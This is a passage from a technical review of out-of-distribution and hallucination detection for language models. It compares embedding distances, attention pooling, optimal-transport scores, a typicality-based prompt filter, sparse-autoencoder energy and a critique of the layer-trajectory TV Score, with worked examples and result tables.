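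Ren and colleagues take a negative relative distance to indicate ID data and a positive one to indicate OOD data, but zero isn't a reliable threshold. Suppose web pages have the same mean embedding as BBC articles and twice the standard deviation in each of 1,024 directions. A typical BBC article then has a D² of 1,024 and a D₀² of 256, so its relative distance is 768, which is positive even though the article is ID. Relative distance can still rank inputs well, but the threshold has to be set using held-out ID data.

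The table gives AUROC for the summariser. Newsroom contains articles from 38 news publications, and the last two columns are far-OOD data.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Input, logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
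| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The logistic regression is a simple classifier trained to tell BBC embeddings from web-page embeddings. It did best on CNN and the Daily Mail, but it gave near and far OOD data similar scores. The relative distance put other news articles between BBC articles and chat dialogues. That ordering is more useful if the model should still summarise other publishers' news.

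The good result for the output Mahalanobis distance may be fragile. When Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test on CNN and Daily Mail articles, they got an AUROC of 0.627, compared with 0.944 in the original test. They appear to have fitted the reference Gaussian to model-written summaries, whereas Ren and colleagues used human-written ones, which may explain the difference.

Translation was harder. Ren and colleagues trained a model to translate English into French and tested it on other kinds of text. The relative input distance had an AUROC of 0.97 on film subtitles and 0.96 on both the Koran and IT documents, but only 0.80 on one set of news articles. On legal text it was 0.39, which means legal text tended to score as more familiar than the ID test data. This may be accurate, because nearly half of the distinct words in the legal text also occurred in the training data, the highest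 share of any test set. The test sets were labeled by source, which doesn't always match how much the text differs from the reference.

Perplexity did worse than chance in these translation tests, with an AUROC of 0.34 on IT documents and 0.36 on subtitles. Hofmann and colleagues got 0.91 on both. They argue that perplexity suits translation because a sentence has few correct translations, so high perplexity usually means the text is unfamiliar. But this should also have helped Ren and colleagues, who used the same training data and a similar model, so the usefulness of perplexity clearly depends on more than the task. One difference is that Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000, but neither group tested whether this matters.

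### Deciding when not to answer

A summariser that rejected every OOD article would reject many that it could summarise well. In selective generation, the model instead abstains on inputs where it is likely to do badly. This requires predicting the quality of each output, which OOD scores were not designed to do.

Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5, with 100 each of BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit posts, and chat dialogues. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each score ranked the summaries by quality. Roughly, τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

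| Score | BBC only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of both percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, the distance barely predicts summary quality. It predicts quality well on the mixed set mainly because it separates the sources, and the model summarises some sources better than others. Perplexity, by contrast, predicts quality on BBC articles, but its τ falls to 0.068 on chat dialogues.

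The combined score adds an article's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. An article at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 120, while one at the 60th and 20th gets 80, so the system declines the first article sooner. When Ren and colleagues raised the share of declined articles step by step, nearly all of the first 30% came from Reddit and the chat dialogues. At almost every step, the remaining summaries had a higher average rating than with either score alone.

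In translation, the combined score correlated better with an automatic measure of quality than perplexity did (τ of 0.36, compared with 0.29). The distance alone beat perplexity only when the system declined to translate more than 65% of the sentences, which few users would accept.

### What averaging can hide

All of these distances start by averaging the token embeddings, but very different texts can have the same average. AP-OOD, a method by Hofmann and colleagues, therefore replaces the plain average.

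Their example uses texts of two tokens with two-dimensional embeddings. Every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). No OOD token is near an ID token, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0). Any score computed from the average, including the Mahalanobis distance, therefore can't be used to tell them apart.

Attention pooling takes a weighted average instead. It uses a vector w, called a query, and gives more weight to tokens that point in the same direction as w:

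weight of token i = exp(β zᵢ·w) / Σₖ exp(β zₖ·w)

The setting β controls how strongly the weights favour similar tokens. With β = 0, all weights are equal and the result is the ordinary mean. Here is the example worked out with w = (1, 1) and β = 1.

| Text | zᵢ·w for the two tokens | Weights | Pooled embedding | Its product with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 2 and −2 | 0.98 and 0.02 | (0.96, 0.96) | 1.93 |
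| OOD | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | (0, 0) | 0 |

AP-OOD pools all the tokens in the reference set in the same way, which also gives 1.93 here. The squared difference from this value is 0 for the ID text and 3.7 for the OOD text.

The full method uses many queries w₁ to w_M and adds up the squared differences:

d² = Σⱼ ( wⱼ · pooled text − wⱼ · pooled reference tokens )²

Training chooses queries that make d² small on the reference data and leaves the language model unchanged. Setting every query to zero would trivially make d² small, so the training objective also subtracts Σⱼ ln ‖wⱼ‖², which rewards long queries. When β = 0 and there are as many queries as dimensions, d² equals the Mahalanobis distance of the averaged embedding for a suitable choice of queries.

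Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on the same kind of BBC summariser. The table gives the percentage of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of BBC articles. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map ID embeddings close to a central point, then uses an input's distance from that point as its score.

| Score on input embeddings | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | Mean |
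|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 99.39 | 88.49 | 51.26 | 3.09 | 60.56 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.16 | 64.02 | 2.43 | 0.17 | 39.69 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.20 | 36.05 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 27.84 |
| AP-OOD | 12.88 | 5.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.67 |

Nearly all of the improvement came on news from other publishers rather than on Reddit stories and chats, almost all of which the Mahalanobis distance already rejected. On output embeddings, AP-OOD averaged 16.26%, compared with 32.33% for Deep SVDD and 63.21% for perplexity.

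These results don't prove that averaging caused the earlier failures. The logistic regression of Ren and colleagues also used averaged embeddings, and its AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.997, higher than AP-OOD's 0.975, so the averages must have contained enough information to separate the two sources. The Mahalanobis distance didn't detect the difference, while the classifier learned which directions mattered by using web pages as background data. The advantage of AP-OOD is that it did nearly as well without any background data. It can also use such data when available, and Hofmann and colleagues report that it then beat logistic regression at every number of background texts they tried.

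In some models, averaging embeddings over more tokens and layers helps. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied text classifiers, which usually represent a sentence by the last-layer embedding of a single special token. They instead averaged the embeddings of all tokens over all layers. Across four ID datasets, this lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 17.4% to 3.1%.

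The gain depended on the kind of shift. AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.98 when the ID data was film reviews and the OOD data was longer film reviews from another source. When the OOD data was news from the same source on unfamiliar topics, AUROC stayed at about 0.84. Averaging over layers seems to recover information about style and length that fine-tuning removes from the last layer, but that information does little to help identify a new topic.

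AP-OOD improved OOD detection much less for translation than for summarisation. Using output embeddings, it accepted 70.37% of OOD sentences on average, compared with 77.08% for perplexity, the next best score. Using input embeddings, it accepted 75.25%. The hardest test set was newstest2014, which consists of news sentences. AP-OOD accepted about 94% of them using output embeddings. The training data also came from a news translation task, so part of the problem may be that these sentences are barely OOD.

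PEGASUS and the translation models have a separate encoder and decoder, but most current language models have only a decoder, which processes the prompt and the answer in the same layers. Ren and colleagues expected their method to carry over to such models but did not test it. Hofmann and colleagues report that AP-OOD also works on Pythia-160M, a decoder-only model with 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They point out that for large models the harder problem is defining the reference, since developers often keep the training data secret and train in several phases on different data. Ordinary embedding distances also do badly on mathematical problems, which led Wang and colleagues to follow embeddings through the layers instead.

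### Transport scores for hallucinations

Several methods apply the Wasserstein distance to generated text, but most try to detect hallucinations, which are outputs that are false or unsupported by the input. This is different from detecting OOD inputs, because a model trained on BBC articles can invent a quotation when summarising one and still summarise a CNN article well.

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) uses a translation model's attention weights to detect hallucinations. Each time the model writes a token, these weights show how much it draws on each token of the source sentence. Averaging them over the whole translation gives one distribution over the source tokens. In many hallucinations, nearly all the weight falls on a few irrelevant tokens, such as the full stop.

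Their first score is the distance from this distribution to a uniform one. The ground cost is 1 for any move between tokens, so the score is the total variation distance. For a source of four tokens, attention of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has a score of 0.2, while (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) has a score of 0.72.

Their second score compares the attention with that of known good translations of similar length.

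1. Collect the attention distributions of translations that an automatic quality measure rates highly.
2. For a new translation, keep only those whose translations are about as long.
3. Compute W₁ to each of them, with the distance between token positions as the ground cost.
4. Average the few smallest distances.

This second score is similar to an OOD score, but its reference set is the model's successful translations, and it depends on the model's behavior as well as the input. A combined detector uses the first score when it is extreme and the second otherwise. Guerreiro and colleagues report that, on 3,415 human-annotated German–English translations, their detector beat all earlier ones that relied only on the translation model. It was also competitive with detectors that use separate models trained on millions of examples.

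*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) measures how far attention is from the uniform distribution, separately for each layer and output token. It treats evenly spread attention as the sign of hallucination, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues look for concentrated attention. Comparing a translation's attention with that of good translations can flag either pattern, provided that good translations rarely show it.

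*Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (Ding, Hu and Fan, 2026) instead measures how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question several times. The method treats each answer as a set of token embeddings from the middle layer, reduces these to 128 dimensions with a random projection, and computes W₂ between every pair of answers. Comparing sets keeps information that averaging the embeddings would lose. In Hofmann and colleagues' two-token example, the ID and OOD texts have the same average embedding, but W₂ between them is 2 because each token has to move 2 units.

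The first of the two scores, AvgWD, is the average distance over all pairs of answers. If two of three answers are identical and the third is 6 units from both, the distances are 0, 6 and 6, and AvgWD is 4. The second score, EigenWD, turns the distances into similarities with a Gaussian kernel and measures how evenly the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are spread. The kernel width is the median distance, so doubling every distance barely changes the score. Unlike AvgWD, EigenWD therefore reflects whether the answers form a few tight groups or are all different, rather than how far apart they are.

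Ding and colleagues tested the scores on five open models and four datasets, and report better average performance than five other methods that need no training. But a model that confidently repeats the same false answer would get a low score, and a request for a poem would get a high one even if every poem were good. Neither score uses reference data, so a high value can't show that a question is unlike the training data.

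*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to test whether genuine and hallucinated answers to the same prompt are spread differently in the embedding space. The average distance between the two distributions was 1.02, compared with 0.34 after shuffling the labels. This shows that the groups differ, but computing the distance requires already knowing which answers are hallucinated.

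### Distance from safe prompts

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses OOD detection as a safety filter. The filter flags any prompt that looks unusual compared with a reference set of about 40,000 harmless prompts. It uses separate embedding models, so it doesn't depend on the language model it protects.

In a simple test with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the ordinary distance from the mean had an AUROC of 0.733, and the Mahalanobis distance had one of 0.944. The full method, T3, replaces both with four features that describe where a prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours, such as whether it falls inside the neighbourhood of any safe prompt. It computes these features with three embedding models and learns which combinations are normal for safe prompts.

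When set to catch 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. This comparison may overstate T3's advantage, because the safe texts were instructions to an assistant and the harmful ones were tweets. A detector could separate them by style alone, and would then also flag harmless tweets. However, Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer wrongly refused prompts than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals, which suggests that style does not fully explain T3's performance.

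Two of the four features also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so a prompt's score can change when those prompts change. A more basic limit is that harmful and unusual are different properties, so a dangerous request in everyday language may look typical and a harmless question about an obscure subject may look unusual.

### Rare features and typing errors

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, score embeddings with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rebuild each token's embedding from a small number of features, which it picks from a very large set. Their energy score is

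energy = (reconstruction error) / s + Σᵢ aᵢ ln( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ )

where s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, aᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. A feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6 per unit of activation, and one active half the time adds nothing. An embedding with twice the median error and one unit of the rare feature has an energy of 2 + 4.6 = 6.6.

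The Mahalanobis distance cannot account for rare features in the same way. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many features overlap, and a covariance matrix does not record how often each one occurs. However, the autoencoder is much larger, with about 537 million numbers in its two main matrices, compared with 17 million in a covariance matrix.

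Suresh and colleagues tested the idea with typing errors. They trained a small model on simple stories without typos. When they then added a typo to every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words of exam questions lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and raised the number of active features. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, whose internal features they could not inspect, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%.

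The feature counts for Llama are harder to interpret than those for the small model. The small model reads text letter by letter, so a typo leaves the number of tokens unchanged. In Llama, a misspelled word often splits into more tokens, which could activate more features even if no single token were unusual. In addition, Llama's autoencoder was trained on chatbot conversations, so a high energy means that a text is unlike those conversations. Llama itself may still have seen plenty of text like it in training.

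### One distance per token in robots

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging in a different way. It monitors robots controlled by models that take in camera images and an instruction, then plan a fixed number of actions, each with its own token. It fits a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position in the plan and uses the largest squared Mahalanobis distance as the score, so a single odd token is enough to raise an alarm.

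This works because every plan has the same length and the first token always represents the first action. News articles lack this structure, so the fortieth token of one has no particular relation to the fortieth token of another.

These models also start from random noise when they plan, so the same camera image can produce different embeddings. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by using the same noise for every distance calculation. They pair the distance with a second detector, which checks whether each new plan agrees with the previous one where the two overlap.

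They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a detector catches every failure without false alarms. The table gives three of their real-world results for two robot models, X-VLA and π₀.₅.

| Task and model | Mahalanobis distance | Agreement between plans | Either detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
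| Blocks, π₀.₅ | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The distance did better on the drawer task, while the agreement between plans did better on the other two. A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and a distance from the training data may not reveal when it fails in a familiar one because it keeps changing its plan.

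## What does the path of an embedding through the layers add?

An embedding's path through the layers can help detect OOD maths problems that distances at a single layer often miss. The main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues on two older models, each fine-tuned on a few hundred arithmetic problems. Their trajectory volatility score (TV Score) measures how much an answer's distance from the reference data changes between layers.

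### What "trajectory" can mean

The embedding trajectories of Wang and colleagues run from layer to layer. In a model with 32 layers, a text of any length gives 33 points, counting the embedding that enters the first layer.

Some researchers instead take the embeddings from one layer and follow them from token to token, so a text of 300 tokens gives 300 points. The D-Score, a 2026 method for detecting hallucinations, works this way.

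Other work uses "trajectory" to mean a text that the model might write next. In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues represent a sentence by how likely the model finds each possible continuation. To compare two sentences, they sample continuations of both, measure how much each continuation's average log probability per token differs between the two sentences, and average these differences. If a continuation's typical token probability is 0.3 after one sentence and 0.2 after the other, its difference is ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41. They found 10 to 20 continuations per sentence sufficient. This method compares the meanings of two texts and doesn't use layers or a reference set.

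### Using every layer without following the path

Lee and colleagues had already combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers, but they needed validation data to choose the weights. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) introduces TRUSTED, a detector for text classifiers that avoids this need by averaging the embeddings across layers.

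1. Average the input's embeddings over all layers, and do the same for the training texts of the class that the classifier predicts for the input.
2. Draw many random directions and project all of these averages onto each one.
3. In each direction, find the share of training texts on either side of the input and keep the smaller share.
4. Average these shares over all directions. The result is the input's depth, and a low depth suggests OOD data.

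If 30% of the training texts lie below the input in one direction and 70% lie above it, that direction contributes 0.3. If the input lies beyond all the training texts, the direction contributes 0. The depth is at most 0.5, which an input reaches when half of the training texts lie on each side of it in every direction.

Depth requires neither a Gaussian assumption nor an inverse covariance matrix, but it can miss deviations along low-variance directions. For Gaussian data with the covariance matrix diag(100, 1), the earlier points A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 5) have depths of about 0.18 and 0.27. A's lower depth makes it look more unusual than B, as it does under W₂, whereas the Mahalanobis distance ranks B as more unusual. Depth understates B's deviation because most random directions include some of the high-variance coordinate.

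Colombo and colleagues tested TRUSTED on classifiers based on BERT and two similar models, using several random seeds and stages of training. Across more than 51,000 configurations, they report an AUROC about 3 percentage points higher than earlier methods achieved. Averaging over layers probably accounts for part of this gain, since Chen, Bi and colleagues found that a similar average greatly improved the Mahalanobis distance.

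However, averaging an embedding over the layers loses their order. A coordinate with the values 1, 5 and 3 at three layers has the same average as one with the values 5, 1 and 3.

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute one number per layer of an image classifier, which gives a curve across the layers. For each layer, they measure the length of the image's embedding along the direction of each class mean, then average these lengths, weighted by the predicted class probabilities. They divide each layer's number by the largest one in the training data, multiply the result by the average training curve's value at that layer, and add up the products. A low total suggests OOD data.

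Suppose the average training curve is (0.5, 0.6, 0.8). An image with this curve scores 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.25. An image whose curve drops at the end, (0.5, 0.6, 0.2), scores 0.77. But an image with the curve (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) also scores 1.25, although its values fall from layer to layer while the training values rise.

The total is a weighted sum with fixed weights, and Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that the method is equivalent to a linear model. Renumbering the layers would leave every score unchanged. In their tests, the method still did better on average than twelve others on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so values from several layers can be useful even if their order doesn't affect the score.

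### Why single-layer distances struggle with maths

Single-layer distances do badly on maths problems partly because embeddings of the questions often reflect shared symbols more than the mathematics involved. In a small example, Wang and colleagues found that "2+3+4=?" had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with "8-0+9=?", a similar problem, but 0.83 with "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?", which requires algebra.

They also used each of five subjects from MATH, a collection of difficult maths problems, as the reference in turn. They embedded the questions with SimCSE, a separate sentence-embedding model, and computed Mahalanobis distances. The AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.89. It was 0.88 with geometry as the reference and counting and probability as the OOD data, but 0.45 when the two were swapped, possibly because the counting and probability questions are more spread out and the geometry questions fall within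 their range.

The answers cause a different problem, because outputs from unrelated kinds of question can have nearly the same embedding. Wang and colleagues call this pattern collapse. For example, "1 + 3" and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4, and even different numbers consist of the same ten digits and a few symbols.

The token duplication rate measures the overlap as one minus the ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens. It averaged 98.9% over seven types of maths problem, compared with 66.4% for translation and 63.2% for summarisation. The rate rises with sample size, so samples of similar size give a fairer comparison.

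| Output | Tokens | Distinct tokens | Duplication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry answers | 2,615 | 75 | 97.1% |
| Translations | 2,500 | 1,065 | 57.4% |
| Summaries | 2,500 | 1,265 | 49.4% |

Outputs that share tokens can still have different embeddings, though. Wang and colleagues plotted the outputs of different subjects and found that they overlapped, but they again used SimCSE and embedded only the answers. An algebra problem and a geometry problem that both have the answer 1 then get exactly the same output embedding. In the language model that solves them, the embedding of the token "1" also depends on the question before it, so pattern collapse may be much weaker in the model's own embeddings than in the plot.

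Longer answers did not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the five MATH subjects with embeddings of full written solutions, the AUROC still ranged from 0.40 to 0.92 across pairs of subjects.

### Early stabilisation

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model, on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. They then measured how far the average output embedding moved between neighbouring layers for new MultiArith problems and for ten OOD datasets.

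The embeddings moved little until about layer 20. After that, the movement increased and soon subsided on MultiArith problems but stayed relatively large on OOD problems. Wang and colleagues call this pattern early stabilisation. They suggest that on ID problems the model has largely finished reasoning by this stage and only makes small adjustments afterwards, whereas on OOD problems it is still far from an answer.

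The measurements show when the embeddings move, but not what the model is computing. The contrast may also be largely due to the fine-tuning. The model was trained on 360 problems for 10,000 steps, with eight problems per step, so it was trained on each problem about 220 times. A model trained on more varied problems might not settle so distinctly on one dataset.

### How the TV Score works

The TV Score compares an answer's path with those of the reference data. It needs access to the embeddings at every layer.

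1. Run the model on the reference problems. At each layer l, average the embeddings of the output tokens to get one vector per problem.
2. Compute the mean μₗ and covariance matrix Σₗ of these vectors, separately for each layer.
3. Let the model answer a new problem, and average the embeddings of its output tokens at each layer in the same way.
4. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance Dₗ² between this average and the reference data at each layer.
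5. Take the absolute change in Dₗ² from each layer to the next, and average these changes.

In symbols, for a model with layers numbered from 0 to L,

TV Score = (1/L) · Σₗ | Dₗ² − Dₗ₋₁² |

where the sum runs from l = 1 to L. Here are the scores for some possible paths with L = 3.

| Squared distances at successive layers | Absolute changes | TV Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12, 12 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
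| 10, 14, 9, 15 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 10, 40, 70, 100 | 30, 30, 30 | 30 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The last path stays far from the reference data at every layer, yet it gets the lowest possible score because the TV Score measures only how the distance changes between layers. Checking the ordinary Mahalanobis distance as well would catch inputs like this one.

A high TV Score doesn't always indicate an erratic path either. When the distance rises at every layer, as in the third path, the score is the last distance minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the distances in between don't affect it. The score also grows with the size of the distances. Multiplying all four distances in the second path by ten would raise its score from 5 to 50.

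The TV Score measures how much an embedding's squared Mahalanobis distance changes between layers, not how far the embedding moves. Wang and colleagues used the distance moved to show early stabilisation. Suppose the reference data has mean 0 and variance 1 in both of two directions at every layer. An embedding that goes from (3, 0) to (0, 3), (−3, 0) and then (0, −3) moves about 4.2 units at each step, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is always 9, so its TV Score is 0.

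The pseudocode in an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't match their formula, because it averages the distances themselves instead of the changes between them. It would give the four paths in the table scores of 11.25, 12, 55 and 50, moving the last path from the lowest score to the second highest. Anyone reproducing their results would need to check which version the released code computes.

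The covariance matrices are also hard to estimate. The distance requires inverting them, but MultiArith's 600 problems are too few for an inverse to exist, because Llama2-7B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and those of GPT2-XL, the other model in the experiment, have 1,600.

The workarounds for this can give very different scores. A pseudo-inverse ignores any deviation in the directions where the reference data is constant. Shrinkage divides the squared deviation in those directions by the added constant λ, so those directions can dominate the distance if λ is small. The single-layer Mahalanobis distances in the experiment have the same problem.

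### Smoothing the path

Wang and colleagues also tried a version with "differential smoothing", which is meant to reduce the effect of outliers along the path. It replaces the embeddings with the differences between embeddings at neighbouring layers and can repeat this up to five times. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

Taking differences removes slow trends, but it doesn't smooth out sudden jumps. For the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, the first differences are 0, 1, −1, 0 and the second differences are 1, −2, 1. The single outlier has become larger and affects more values.

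The covariance matrix for the differences is also doubtful. For a single round of differences, Wang and colleagues add the covariance matrices of the two layers, which is correct only if the embeddings at those layers are uncorrelated. In these models, each layer adds its result to the previous embedding, so embeddings at neighbouring layers are usually strongly correlated. If a coordinate has a variance of 1 at both layers and a correlation of 0.95 between them, the variance of the difference is 0.1, but the formula uses 2. The squared distance along that coordinate is then 20 times too small. Computing the covariance matrix directly from the differences in the reference data would avoid this error.

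### The theorem does not support the method

Wang and colleagues use a theorem to explain why trajectories should be useful when pattern collapse occurs. It concerns the volatility of each coordinate, or its average absolute change from layer to layer. According to the theorem, two inputs are more likely to have different volatilities if their paths must end at the same point than if their endpoints can vary.

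The theorem assumes that the embeddings are drawn uniformly from all of d-dimensional space, but no such probability distribution exists, because a constant density over an infinite space integrates to zero or infinity rather than 1.

The claim still fails with a proper continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. Two continuous quantities are almost never exactly equal, so two independent inputs have different volatilities with probability 1, whether or not their endpoints are fixed.

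The end of the proof reduces the two cases to systems of linear equations, Ax = 0 for fixed endpoints and Ax = −c for varying ones. The mistake is the conclusion that the second system has more solutions. Its solutions are those of the first system shifted by a constant. For example, x₁ − x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 1 describe parallel lines in the plane. Neither line is larger, and a point drawn from a Gaussian has probability zero of landing on either.

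The typical size of the difference in volatility is more useful to know, and pattern collapse can reduce it rather than increase it. Take a path with one coordinate and one step, and suppose that its starting point follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every path ends at 0, the volatility is the starting point's distance from 0. If the endpoints instead follow the same bell curve independently, the change from start to end has a standard deviation of √2, and the typical difference in volatility between two inputs is 41% larger than when every path ends at 0.

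Wang and colleagues also infer from their proof that the score should work better in models with more layers. In support, they say that GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, had better average results than Llama2-7B. But without smoothing, the mean of the far-OOD and near-OOD AUROCs was lower for GPT2-XL (0.942) than for Llama2-7B (0.957). The two models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them couldn't establish whether more layers help.

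### The original experiment

The case for the TV Score therefore rests on its results. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 360 MultiArith problems and used the other 240 as ID test data. The far-OOD data was the five MATH subjects, and the near-OOD data was five other sets of word problems, including GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, and AddSub, whose problems involve only addition and subtraction. They chose these datasets partly because the models could solve almost none of the problems before fine-tuning, but low accuracy is a questionable test of whether data is OOD.

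The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets in each group.

| Score | Llama2-7B, far | Llama2-7B, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.787 | 0.601 | 0.705 | 0.671 |
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| TV Score | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |
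| TV Score, smoothed | 0.933 | 0.570 | 0.965 | 0.942 |

The TV Score without smoothing beat every older method on both models, by an especially wide margin on Llama2-7B's near-OOD data. The output distance scored below chance on that data because the OOD answers were usually closer to the reference data than new MultiArith answers were. It did much better on GPT2-XL, scoring 0.78 and 0.79, which is further evidence that pattern collapse leaves some information about the question in a model's own output embeddings.

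Smoothing lowered the near-OOD result for Llama2-7B from 0.926 to 0.570, even though Wang and colleagues reported the best of five smoothing orders. Smoothing did help GPT2-XL on far-OOD data. Without OOD data to test on, there is no obvious way to know whether smoothing will help, so the plain score is the safer choice.

The averages also obscure a much worse result on one dataset, AddSub. On Llama2-7B, catching 95% of the OOD problems meant wrongly flagging 13% to 17% of MultiArith problems for four of the near-OOD datasets, but 83% for AddSub. AddSub may be too similar to MultiArith, which contains many problems that combine addition and subtraction.

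A fairer test would include other methods that use several layers. The input distance in this experiment came from the first layer and the output distance from the last, although Anthony and Kamnitsas had found that a layer in between can work best for medical images. None of the five older methods that Wang and colleagues tested combined distances from different layers, so the experiment can't show whether the TV Score did well because it follows changes between layers or just because it uses more layers. Comparing the TV Score with the average Mahalanobis distance over all layers would help to answer this.

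Chance is also a concern because there are only 240 ID test problems. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of OOD problems and found that AUROC usually varied by less than half a percentage point. But they compared every sample with the same 240 MultiArith problems, so the variation they measured doesn't include the effect of using different ID problems or repeating the fine-tuning.

### Setting a threshold and predicting correct answers

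Wang and colleagues also tested the TV Score with a fixed threshold. For each OOD dataset, they used a sample of its problems to choose the threshold with the largest gap between the share of OOD problems caught and the share of ID problems wrongly flagged, then applied that threshold to the remaining OOD problems. On Llama2-7B, the score caught 94.7% of far-OOD and 90.3% of near-OOD problems on average, compared with 73.4% and 71.7% for the input distance.

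They call these figures accuracy, but the figures are based only on OOD problems, so they don't count false alarms. A detector that flagged everything would get 100%. Choosing the threshold this way also requires examples of the same OOD data that the detector will face, which developers seldom have.

The TV Score was much worse at predicting whether the model's answer was correct. On Llama2-7B, its Kendall's τ with correctness was about 0.16 on both far-OOD and near-OOD data, each mixed with ID data. The best older methods reached 0.08 and 0.07, respectively. If half of the answers were correct, a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.71 with the usual correction for ties, and a τ of 0.16 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.61 for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

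This is surprisingly low for a score that separated MultiArith from MATH almost perfectly. If the fine-tuned model had solved nearly all of the MultiArith problems and almost none of the MATH problems, τ should have been close to its maximum. The model may have got many MultiArith problems wrong, but the marking may also have been inaccurate. Wang and colleagues counted an output as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, so an output of 14 could count as correct when the answer was 4.

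### Multiple-choice questions and newer models

Multiple-choice answers should suffer from pattern collapse even more than numbers, since there are only four possible answers. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama2-7B separately on each of eight high-school subjects from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and used the other seven as OOD data each time. Perplexity barely worked, while the TV Score was roughly as good as the Mahalanobis distance on the input. Compared with that distance, the TV Score did better on closely related subjects, such as mathematics and statistics, and worse on some other pairs, such as physics and geography.

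This makes the advantage of trajectories look narrower than in the arithmetic experiment. When the subject is already clear from the input, a distance computed before the model answers may be enough, and it takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

The experiments also used older models, GPT-2 from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, which Wang and colleagues trained on problems paired with short final answers. Current models often write long solutions before they answer, and averaging the embeddings over such a solution would give a very different path from averaging over a few digits. Wang and colleagues tested written solutions only with single-layer distances, so their results don't show how the TV Score would behave on them. A difference in length between ID and OOD answers could also affect the score, because an average over fewer tokens is usually noisier.

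### Trajectories as a sign of hallucination

More recent trajectory scores are mostly meant to detect hallucinations. *D²HScore* (2025) combines the spread of token embeddings within each layer with the change in the embeddings of important tokens from one layer to the next. It uses the model's attention to identify the important tokens.

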